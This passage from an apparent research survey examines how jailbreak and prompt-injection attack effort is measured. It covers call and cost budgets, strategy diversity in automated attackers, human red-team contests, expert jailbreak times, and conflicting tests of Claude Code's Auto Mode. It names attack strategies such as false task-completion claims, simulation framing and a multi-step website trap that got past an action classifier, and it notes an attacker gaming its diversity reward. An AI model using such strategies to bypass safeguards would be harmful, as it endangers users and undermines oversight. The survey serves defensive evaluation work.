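*Fair ASR* found that the attack needing fewer calls to the target sometimes needed more calls to the attacking model. ReNeLLM achieved 60% of JailbreakBench goals on Llama 3.1 8B with a budget of one target call per request, while PAIR needed 13. But ReNeLLM made an average of 17.5 calls to its attacking model, compared with 7.1 for PAIR, because it keeps rewriting a prompt until a filter accepts it. ReNeLLM is more dangerous if the target's provider suspends accounts quickly. PAIR may be cheaper for someone who pays for every call to the attacking model.

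An attacker can also do most of the search on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find strings on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, then tried them on Qwen3-8B, which is 16 times as large. The strings achieved 15% of goals, and more computing on the small model improved that result little. A count of calls to the target would leave out nearly all of this search.

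Computation has the advantage of not depending on hardware or prices, but it is hidden for closed models and rises automatically with the size of the target. GCG needed 20 times as much computation to reach 50% risk on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as on the 0.5-billion version. Each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation, so most of that increase comes from the model's size rather than from a harder search. When the target is a commercial service, the provider's computers do this work and the attacker pays per token.

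Work done before the test is even harder to count. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) points out that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as an attack requiring zero FLOPs. The same problem applies to CodeAttack, whose templates took people time to invent. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (March 2026) compares four kinds of attack and finds that prompting-based attacks use computation more efficiently than optimisation-based ones. Some of that efficiency may come from human effort that the comparison leaves out.

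The best attack can depend on how the budget is measured. A Best-of-N attacker can use a budget to try new variations of a prompt or to get several responses to the same variation. Earlier researchers favoured one response per variation. Biroli finds that getting several can reduce computation, but not the number of calls to the target model. The computation probably falls because a model can process a prompt once and reuse that work for several responses.

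Money is the measure of attack effort closest to what a real attacker has to decide. Hughes and colleagues calculated the cost of Best-of-N at 2024 prices, including the GPT-4o judge. The table shows the smallest budget they listed that reached an ASR of about 50%.

| Target | Attempts per request | ASR | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 50 | 54% | $1.61 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 49% | $8.66 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 250 | 50% | $40.57 |
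| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10,000 | 50% | $3,427.66 |

Attacking Gemini 1.5 Pro took 100 times as many attempts as attacking GPT-4o but cost almost 400 times as much. Later gains also cost more than early ones. On GPT-4o, the first 49 percentage points of ASR cost 18 cents each, while raising it from 74% to 89% cost another $779, or about $55 per point. The totals also depend on the judge, which accounted for 95% of the cost for the cheapest targets. An attacker who read the responses personally would spend time instead of that money.

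### Thousands of attacks, few strategies

Calls, computation and money measure the resources an attacker uses, but not how much of the space of possible attacks the attacker has searched, because many attempts may be near-copies of one another.

Zhang and colleagues found an extreme case in their own experiment, where they had sent the same disguised request 100 times to a target at a temperature of zero. Small technical variations made the responses differ slightly, and each one looked genuine, but the 100 attempts amounted to one attempt repeated. They reran the whole experiment at a temperature of 1 and now recommend dividing the number of distinct responses to each request by the number of attempts. A value near 1 suggests that the attempts differ, and in their main results it was between 0.97 and 1.00. A low value is a warning that attempts may be repeats, but it isn't proof, because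 a filter that blocks every attempt also returns the same refusal each time.

The defence also affects whether another attempt gives the attacker a new chance. On Gemma 2 9B, SAGE stopped 99.8% of individual attempts and a separate classifier stopped 95.6%, so about 20 of 10,000 attempts got past SAGE and about 440 got past the classifier. Yet the attacker succeeded on 12 of the 100 requests against SAGE and 10 against the classifier. SAGE's failures were spread across different requests because the target model makes a new, partly random assessment on each attempt, while the classifier failed repeatedly on the same few requests.

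Counting distinct responses doesn't show whether an attacker is just rewording one idea. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026), by a different team from *Fair ASR*, looked for this problem in collections of prompt injections. Developers often collect the attacks that succeed in red teaming and train the target to resist them. The researchers ran two attackers, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on 560 simulated tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful injections, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282.

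They then trained the target on each collection and attacked it on 40 AgentDojo tasks with three methods not used in its training. They repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, and trained each model in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by imitating correct behaviour. The table shows how many tasks the most successful of the three attacks broke.

| Target and training | Trained on RL-Hammer's injections | Trained on PISmith's injections |
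|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four cases, but only the first difference is large. The other three are only one or two tasks each, which chance could easily explain. Zorz (2026) adds in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B. The results are therefore reasonable evidence that a larger collection doesn't necessarily improve protection, but weak evidence that it makes protection worse.

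*PIPETTE*'s explanation is that both attackers kept reusing a few strategies, such as telling the agent that the user's task was already finished. Both attackers include rewards for variety, but these compare wording rather than strategy. The RL-Hammer paper had reported that its attacker could earn the reward for variety by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes another automated attacker, cites this problem and reports the diversity of techniques alongside the ASR.

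To measure strategies instead of wording, the *PIPETTE* researchers used a procedure with three steps:

1. A language model reads each successful injection and describes how it diverts the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers.
2. A statistical method reduces thousands of these descriptions to a short list of basic strategies.
3. Another language model rates how well the strategies on the list explain an injection from outside the collection, on a scale that the researchers convert to run from 0 to 1.

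If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its list of strategies should explain outside injections better as training continues. RL-Hammer's score on this measure levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama 3.1 8B, and PISmith's stopped rising after the first two of nine measurements. Thousands of later successes added almost nothing to the range of strategies. The scores depend on language models' judgement and on one family of outside injections, so they are better for comparing trends than for counting strategies exactly.

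The number of attempts can greatly overstate how many different attacks were tried. Suppose an attacker has five strategies, each with an independent 5% chance of working on a new target, and rewording a strategy never changes whether it works. After 1,000 attempts using all five strategies, the attacker's chance of success is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Treating the 1,000 attempts as independent would give almost exactly 100%.

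Real attacks lie between these two extremes. Best-of-N uses the same strategy in every attempt, but its random variations kept producing new successes against undefended models for thousands of attempts. Against SAGE, the same kind of variation produced almost no successes in 100 attempts.

*PIPETTE* also built an attacker that earns a reward when a successful injection uses a strategy missing from its list. Its scores reached about 0.60 on Qwen3-4B and 0.77 on Llama 3.1 8B. Against agents trained on this attacker's injections, attackers that could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 AgentDojo tasks. The method of training the agents had also changed, so that low rate doesn't measure the benefit of varied attacks alone. The attacker's higher scores aren't independent evidence either, because it was trained on the same kind of rating used to compare it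 with the other attackers.

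## What human red teams find, and how skill and time matter

The automated attackers in the *PIPETTE* experiments kept reusing a few strategies. People can invent a new strategy when the old ones fail, but they differ widely in skill and persistence, and nobody can reset their memory between attempts. Researchers have studied human attackers in supervised exercises and public contests, and have timed experts.

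### Professionals with 30 minutes per request

By 2024, attacks on HarmBench had near-zero success rates against several new defences, but these were mostly automated attacks that sent a single prompt. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, tested four defences, each protecting the small open model Llama 3 8B, against experienced human red-teamers. Most of the red-teamers had tested at least three leading models before those models were released. They used a chat window and could take as many turns as they liked, but they couldn't see the model's internal states or output scores.

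Each red-teamer had up to 30 minutes per request. Up to three could try the same request, without seeing each other's attempts. At least one human reviewer and then GPT-4o checked every apparent success. The table shows the share of 240 requests on which the red-teamers succeeded, the share on which at least one of six automated attacks succeeded, and the average time per human success.

| Defence | Human red-teamers | Six automated attacks combined | Time per human success |
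|---|---|---|---|
| RR (the Circuit Breakers method) | 52% | 8% | 13.9 minutes |
| LAT | 75% | 10% | 17.3 minutes |
| DERTA | 88% | 68% | 12.6 minutes |
| CYGNET | 70% | 0% (developers' tests) | 16.5 minutes |

On the first three defences, the red-teamers beat the combined automated attacks by 20 to 65 percentage points. Skill wasn't their only advantage, since about 92% of their successes took more than one turn and the automated attacks were all limited to one. Crescendo, which escalates over a conversation, was left out because its code wasn't yet public. Li and colleagues warn against concluding that people are better attackers in general, and note that human red teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

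The results also show that automated tests can hide differences between defences. RR and LAT looked about equally strong against the automated attacks, but people succeeded on far more requests against LAT than against RR.

The average times are a poor measure of how well a defence works because they leave out failed requests. People succeeded least often against RR, where almost half of requests failed, yet their successes took less time than those against LAT or CYGNET. Counting each failure as a full 30 minutes gives averages of about 22 minutes for RR, 20 for LAT and CYGNET, and 15 for DERTA.

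Knowledge of the subject may matter as well as skill at jailbreaking. In a separate experiment, the red-teamers tried to recover biological knowledge that developers had tried to remove from a model by further training. They had no technical background in biosecurity and struggled with the 30-minute limit, so Li and colleagues lifted it. The red-teamers then spent a total of 240 hours on 43 questions, but still succeeded less often than against any of the four defences in the table. Li and colleagues suspect that an attacker needs expertise in the field to extract highly technical knowledge. The training may also have removed some of the knowledge, in which case no attacker could recover it.

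Experience with one defence didn't always carry over to the next. One red-teamer reported that a trick that had often worked on CYGNET was nearly useless against LAT, so they had to find a new one. A second found that CYGNET resisted tactics that had worked on DERTA, which added 10 to 15 minutes to each successful attack.

### Two public contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has run much larger tests with volunteers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest to make AI agents break their rules, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest limited to prompt injection. In both contests, the organisers hid the models' names and gave contestants immediate feedback.

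| | Agent contest | Prompt-injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8 March to 6 April 2025 | Three weeks in late 2025 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prizes | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Targets | 22 models in 44 scenarios | 13 models in 41 scenarios |
| Forms of attack | Chat messages and planted text | Planted text |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |

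The success rate in each contest depends on what is counted. In the prompt-injection contest, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Contestants could read the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attack for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. Against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, contestants succeeded in 0.5% of attempts but in 13 of the 37 scenarios (35%) that counted towards the results. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they succeeded in 8.5% of attempts and in all 37 scenarios.

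In the agent contest, 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The published average attack success rate (ASR) is higher, at 12.7%, probably because it counts user sessions instead of attempts. Every model eventually failed in every scenario, so the rate is 100% if you count the model-scenario pairs with at least one successful attack.

Similar shares of attempts succeeded in the two contests (3.4% and 3.2%), but the agents weren't necessarily equally vulnerable. The later contest used newer models, and in most scenarios the agent also had to hide the attack from the user in its final reply. The form of attack also made a large difference in the agent contest, where the average attack success rate was 27.1% for planted instructions and 5.7% for chat messages.

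The share of successful attempts also depends on contestants' choices. It falls when they keep trying a hard scenario and rises when they reuse a working attack. Prizes influence these choices. The agent contest rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a target. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues instead rewarded short injections, with $200 for the shortest successful one on each challenge.

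Dziemian and colleagues tried to limit the effects of self-selection by showing each participant the models under different false names and in a different order. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the number of attackers had no clear relation to the success rate. The ranking of models is therefore more trustworthy than the success rates themselves, although some models may have had more skilled attackers than others.

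Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. Contestants saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, and few real attackers would know that much. But a more skilled or persistent attacker with the same information could exceed those rates.

The researchers also asked providers to turn off any filters around the models, so the results don't describe complete products. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Gray Swan repeated the prompt-injection contest several times up to August 2026. It also describes a newer three-week contest against agents running in the software that customers use.

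### How much comes from a few people

In the prompt-injection contest, the 50 most active people, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% of attempts and 88% of successes. If the same 50 people led on both counts, they averaged about 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, while the other 414 averaged about 80 attempts and 2.5 successes.

On these figures, both groups succeeded in about 3% of their attempts, so the leaders' advantage came mainly from persistence. The leaders may still have been more skilled, since a skilled attacker who chooses harder targets can have an ordinary success rate. A random sample of 50 contestants would probably have found far fewer successful attacks, mainly because most would have stopped early.

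Skill shows more clearly in how widely an attack works. Dziemian and colleagues found five templates that worked in several scenarios with only small changes, and four of them each came from a single person. The most successful template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without the contestant who came up with it, the agents might have looked considerably safer.

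The contest provides only indirect evidence about how fast people learn. For most models, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so the success rate did not steadily improve. Successes against several models came faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because contestants were reusing a method that had worked. These counts combine everyone's attempts, so experienced people leaving and beginners joining could hide individual learning.

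The agent contest is another hint that practice helps attackers. OpenAI's o3 was added late, when contestants had already practised on other models and could start with their best attacks. The organisers warn that this may have inflated the success rate of attacks on o3.

### How far an attack transfers

Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models in the contest and on two others. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the more vulnerable models, succeeded 25% to 64% of the time on other vulnerable models but never on Claude Opus 4.5.

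An attacker who practises on an easy target may therefore learn little that works on a hard one. However, the 44 attacks transferred so well perhaps partly because they came from only 13 scenarios, presumably some of the easiest. An attack can also fail when repeated on the same model. Even on the models where repeated attacks succeeded most often, some worked only about half the time.

Once a skilled person has found an attack, others can use it without the same skill. The agent contest's organisers collected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. One attempt per scenario broke 20% to 60% of scenarios, depending on the model, and ten attempts broke nearly all of them on most models. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which contestants had not attacked. A beginner with this collection would need about ten attempts per scenario, although finding the attacks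 took almost 2,000 people one month.

### Hours to a working jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, has found universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of harmful requests, for every system it has examined. Even when every system eventually fails, the time an expert needs to break one can still indicate how strong its defences are.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one and more than seven hours on the other, about 40 times as long. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives times for different kinds of misuse. The news site The Decoder reports AISI's result for GPT-5.5.

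| Target | Type of misuse | Expert time | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of two models released six months apart | Biological | 10 minutes | December 2025 |
| Second of the two | Biological | Over 7 hours | December 2025 |
| A model tested for several kinds of misuse | Biological | 5 hours | December 2025 |
| The same model | Other harmful content | 10 minutes | December 2025 |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyberattacks | 6 hours | April 2026 |

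A single jailbreak time for a whole model can therefore be misleading, because developers protect some subjects much better than others. The GPT-5.5 jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, including tasks in which the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version.

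AISI also tested GPT-5.6 before its launch. Penligent, a security company, reports from OpenAI's system card that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing, some within hours. OpenAI says its later model GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but we can't tell from that comparison how many more hours an expert would need to jailbreak it.

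How long an attack takes an expert depends on what the expert already knows. The 10-minute attack in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* used a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour one required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer to develop a similar attack. If someone published it, a novice could copy it in minutes.

What red teams find also depends on their access and feedback. For one test of its biological safeguards, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of them, versions of the model with some protections removed, and internal policy guidance. AISI could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and OpenAI switched off some safeguards so that testers could attack the others separately. An equally skilled outsider without this help would probably take longer.

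Expert hours are harder to interpret when red teamers use automated tools. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how, when one system refused a request, AISI's team used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it complied. An hour spent this way involves many more calls to the target model than an hour of typing, so a report of expert time should also give the number of calls.

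Chance affects these times as well. If an expert were equally likely to succeed in every minute of work, the times for two equally strong defences would differ by a factor of two or more in two out of three comparisons, and by a factor of 40 or more in only about 5%. So the gap between 10 minutes and seven hours is good evidence of a real difference for those experts, but the gap between five and seven hours is almost no evidence of one.

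Another alternative to a success rate is the amount of money an attacker needs. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak a model reliably, and finds that this amount differs more than hundredfold between four leading models. This measure also depends on human skill. FAR.AI explains in *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast about the leaderboard, that it combined known jailbreaks into about 1,500 attacks. It combined some at random, while an expert steered others towards techniques that seemed likely to work.

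### People compared with automated attackers

People clearly outperformed automated attacks in the older studies. In an August 2024 study, they did better than all six automated attacks. In an October 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues, the contestants together beat an automated search, even though they faced a stricter test that required the agent to complete the user's task as well as the attacker's.

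The evidence became more mixed in 2026. In February, AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Later, attacks generated by OpenAI's GPT-Red worked far better against GPT-5.1 than attacks written by human contestants.

The people in these comparisons range from the professionals employed by Li and colleagues to volunteers in public contests. GPT-Red's lead over contest entries doesn't show how it would compare with a few experts who had several days and their own automated tools.

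The tests of GPT-5.6 suggest that such experts still find attacks that large automated searches miss. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, yet AISI still found some in every round of testing before launch. The evidence is incomplete because OpenAI may have run some of its search after AISI's tests, and AISI may have used automated methods too.

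The forecast by Panfilov and colleagues implies that people will find fewer failures as targets become more capable, but the contests so far provide little support for this. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak relation between a model's score on GPQA, a difficult science exam, and its success rate under attack (a correlation of −0.31 across 13 models, which could easily be due to chance). AISI found a similarly weak relation when it replayed attacks from the agent contest, and attributes the strength of safeguards mostly to the effort that developers put into them. More capable models could still be harder for people to break, but the models in these studies differed so much in their safety training that a modest effect would be hard to detect.

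## Tests of deployed products that gave different answers

Dziemian and colleagues asked providers to turn off the filters around their models for the prompt-injection contest. Customers use products with the filters on, and tests of those products can disagree just as widely. In August 2026, two evaluations of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, came less than three weeks apart and produced attack success rates of 0% and up to 80%.

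### Claude Code's Auto Mode

Claude Code runs on a developer's computer, where it can open web pages, edit files and execute commands. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve actions, and users approve 97% of these requests, many probably without much thought. In Auto Mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's environment. A separate filter checks incoming web pages and files for prompt injections and warns the model about any it finds.

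Anthropic made Auto Mode the default for most subscribers on 14 August. A week earlier, in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it published a test it had commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs, which ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in Auto Mode, and the result was the same for two other Claude models.

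Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who blogs as wunderwuzzi, published *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* on 26 August 2026. He had asked Claude Code to summarise a website he had built as a trap, and the agent ran his code. He tested three variants of the attack five times each. Two variants each worked in three runs and the other worked in four, according to Crosley in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*.

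| | Trajectory Labs | Rehberger |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Opus 5 and two others | Opus 5 |
| Attacks designed for | An older model, Opus 4.7 | Claude Code in Auto Mode |
| Variety | 72 scenarios | One attack in three variants |
| Runs per model | 720 | 15 |
| Criterion for success | An irreversible harmful action, such as leaking private data | The attacker's code runs on the user's computer |
| Attack success rate | 0% | 60% to 80% |

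Trajectory Labs tested Claude Code 2.1.205, the latest version on 17 July. Rehberger published almost six weeks later, so he may have attacked a newer version. An update could explain part of the difference in results, but the product probably changed much less between the tests than the attackers differed from each other.

Trajectory Labs tested Opus 5 with attacks that nobody had adapted to it, while Rehberger designed his attack around Claude Code's behavior. He expected the agent to refuse the most obviously dangerous step, so he arranged the website so that the more cautious alternative would also run his code. Each step looked reasonable by itself, so a classifier that reviews individual actions had little basis for blocking any of them.

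The outcomes counted as success are similarly severe, since code running on a user's computer can go on to steal data, but the attacks may be of different types. The programmer Simon Willison agreed with a reader on his blog (Willison (2026)) that Rehberger's attack is not a classic prompt injection, because Claude never followed a planted instruction. He calls it a "confused environment attack". On this view the two tests measured different things, and both figures are correct, as Cornelißen (2026) says in *0,00 Prozent im Test, 80 Prozent im Angriff*. Cornelißen adds that a second researcher got past Auto Mode by a quite different route, so the weakness was not limited to one trick.

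Trajectory Labs' attacks were strong enough to succeed in 19.03% of attempts against Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, when it ran GPT-5.6 Sol without its automatic review, and in 5.83% with the review on. (OpenAI released a new version of the review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.) Against the three Claude models with Auto Mode off, the average success rate was only 0.09%, or about two successes in 2,160 attempts if each model faced all 720. Auto Mode therefore had almost no successful attacks to stop, so the 0% success rate with it on is mainly evidence about the models.

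Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" and did not treat the attack as a vulnerability to fix. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* quotes Rehberger's paraphrase of the company's description of Auto Mode as "a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee". Crosley writes that Rehberger found this hard to reconcile with the publicity for the 0.00% result. In its announcement, Anthropic had said that Auto Mode does not eliminate risk and recommended that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

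On 1 September, Anthropic changed the product again, releasing a version of Claude Code that approves fewer kinds of action automatically. Crosley points out that Anthropic didn't say in the release notes whether the new rules would stop Rehberger's attack. The two August figures may not apply to this version.

### How much a zero rules out

A test with no successes does not show that the true rate is zero. For n independent runs, the highest success probability p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that leaves a 5% chance of n failures:

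(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 720 runs, the upper bound is 3/720, or about 0.4%.

That bound assumes the runs are independent. The ten runs of each scenario share the same task and planted text, so a scenario that fails once may well fail every time. If each scenario counts as a single observation, n is 72 and the upper bound is 3/72, or 4.2%.

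The lower bound applies to the average success rate if Trajectory Labs ran the same 72 scenarios again. The higher bound is safer for new scenarios of the same kind, provided the 72 are a fair sample of that kind. The limit for any single scenario is much looser, because with n = 10 the exact formula allows a success rate of up to 26%.

None of these bounds covers Rehberger's attack, which was not among the 72 scenarios and did not resemble a random draw from them. Running the same scenarios another 100,000 times would lower the first bound to nearly zero, but his attack would be just as likely to work.

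Rehberger's sample was very small. The 95% confidence interval for three successes in five runs is about 15% to 95%, so the difference between his 60% and 80% results could easily be chance. But even 15% is far above 4.2%, so the small sample doesn't explain the disagreement with Trajectory Labs. He calls his results "representative for a motivated attack, but not comprehensive".

Selection also skews the published results. A researcher who spends a week attacking Auto Mode and fails has little to publish, while a successful attack on a product with an advertised rate of 0.00% makes the news. Published break-ins show that a product can fail, but not how many equally skilled people tried and gave up. Companies have the opposite incentive, to advertise the tests in which their products did well.

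### Harder cases without a stronger attacker

Other tests of Auto Mode gave different figures. In one, Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 13.6% of these commands, while Auto Mode's classifier blocked 89% and missed about 11%.

Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement could have come from attacks that Apollo shared with Anthropic. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic never saw, the stronger classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught.

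*Measuring the Permission Gate* describes an independent test of Claude Code's Auto Mode with no attacker. Its 128 prompts made the user's aim clear but left open how far the agent was allowed to go, for example in deleting old files. Anthropic had reported that Auto Mode's classifier missed 17% of overreaching actions in real use. On the ambiguous prompts it missed 81.0%, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the misses were file edits, which Auto Mode allows inside the project folder without review.

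These miss rates measure how often the classifier allowed dangerous actions that an agent had already proposed, so they can't be compared directly with the 0% from Trajectory Labs. An injection succeeds only if the model follows it and the classifier then approves the resulting action, so a system whose classifier misses 11% of dangerous commands can still pass a particular injection test almost every time. The test of ambiguous prompts also used an older model, Sonnet 4.6.

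### The US government's agent-hijacking test

The Auto Mode tests differed in attacker, scenarios, criterion and possibly version. A January 2025 US government evaluation changed fewer things at once. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested an agent built on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models that best resisted injections on AgentDojo. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI then organised a red-teaming exercise with its British counterpart, AISI, to develop attacks for this model, and the strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

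The red team wrote its attacks using a random selection of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated office and measured them on the remaining tasks, so the 81% does not come from fitting the attacks to the test cases. The attacks also worked in the travel, banking and Slack environments, which they were not designed for. An outsider who knows the model but not the details of the agent's work could probably have used them too.

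The upgraded Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor. An evaluator who reran only those attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the remaining weakness. The comparison doesn't show whether the upgrade also helped against the new attacks, because CAISI published no figure for how the earlier model performed against them. It also doesn't separate the effect of the red team's skill from the effects of its effort or the feedback it received.

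CAISI separately measured the effect of repeating attacks. When it tried each attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate across five attack goals rose from 57% to 80%. The goals ranged from sending a stranger a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom.

If every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt, at least one of three attempts would already succeed 92% of the time, so some attacks must have failed nearly always while others worked right away. The average also counts the harmless email and the ransom equally, although the ransom does far more damage. CAISI recommends looking at each goal separately because a low success rate for mass data theft may matter more than a high one for a pointless email.

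CAISI has continued this work and found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remained more vulnerable to hijacking than leading US models.

### What system cards state about the attacker

Developers now publish some of these details in system cards. Anthropic's February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 separates injection results by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. VentureBeat reports that attacks on the model never succeeded in a coding environment, even after 200 attempts with no added safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

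The table also includes figures from Anthropic's later card for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised in hugobowne's *Prompt Injection Robustness*. ART is a prompt-injection benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that ran the public contests.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, no safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
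| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, no safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Mythos Preview | ART | 1 | 0.6% |
| Mythos Preview | ART | 100 | 4.8% |
| Most vulnerable Gemini model | ART | 100 | 75.6% |

Attack success rates of 0%, 17.8%, 57.1% and 78.6% are all accurate for Opus 4.6. In the computer-use tests, an attacker with 200 attempts against the safeguards was more than three times as likely to succeed as an attacker with one attempt and no safeguards, so a claim about safeguards must include the number of attempts.

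The single-attempt figure for Mythos Preview is uncertain because another line of the same summary gives 0.1%. Anthropic, a competitor of Google, reported the Gemini figure in its own card, so the figure doesn't show how Google tests its models. But it does come from the same outside benchmark as the Mythos figures.

For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reported a 0.41% success rate for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, with 200 attempts per scenario. The rate for Opus 4.8 was 2.09%, according to Digital Applied (2026). The meaning of these rates depends on whether they count scenarios or individual attempts. If 0.41% is the share of scenarios broken within 200 attempts, Fable 5 was extremely hard to attack. If it is the share of individual attempts that succeeded, 200 independent attempts would have a 56% chance of at least one success.

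Opus 4.8 had a worse coding result than the earlier Opus 4.6, at 2.09% compared with 0%. The newer model may have been easier to hijack, or Anthropic may have made its attacks or scenarios harder between February and June. Readers can't tell which from the two cards unless the attacker stayed the same.

OpenAI says it tested GPT-6 Astra, released in the autumn, by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing, running new automated red-teaming with its latest internal attackers, and having people inside and outside the company look for jailbreaks. The reruns can show whether old weaknesses have returned, but only the other two methods can find new ones.

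OpenAI also reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, a large improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 59%. But a rate per request, like GPT-5.6's rate per call against GPT-Red, doesn't show how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed.

Besides these refusals, OpenAI uses classifiers and looks for misuse after the fact. It has also trained Astra to be more cautious with users it has flagged as high-risk. A person who sends many hostile prompts may therefore face a stricter target than they did at the start, and a forecast of their success based on the first few attempts would then be too high. An attacker who spreads the attempts over several accounts might avoid this stricter treatment.

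TechRepublic cautions that GPT-5.6's results against GPT-Red do not measure the probability of a breach in real use. The same is true of every figure in these cards, because none accounts for how often real attackers try or which methods they choose.

### Single prompts and conversations

*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), a May 2026 study by the networking and security company Cisco, compared two kinds of attacker across 15 commercial models. One sent 2,006 single prompts to each model, while the other made a total of 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where it could respond to refusals. Cisco tested the models through the developers' programming interfaces, without the filters and instructions that a finished product would add. The company sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that models are vulnerable.

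| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

The ranking changes with the type of attack. GPT-5.4 looks far safer than Nova 2 Lite against single prompts but considerably less safe in conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the rates for single prompts and conversations differ by more than 15 percentage points.

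Conley and Chang attribute the increases to attackers who can adapt, but the Nova results suggest this may not be the full explanation. An attacker with several turns can send the best single prompt first and stop if it works. With the same requests and the same judge, a competent attacker should therefore do at least as well in a conversation as with a single prompt. But all three Nova models resisted attacks much better in conversations, so the two tests must have differed in something besides the number of turns, such as the requests or the quality of the prompts. The same differences may have inflated some of the increases for other models.

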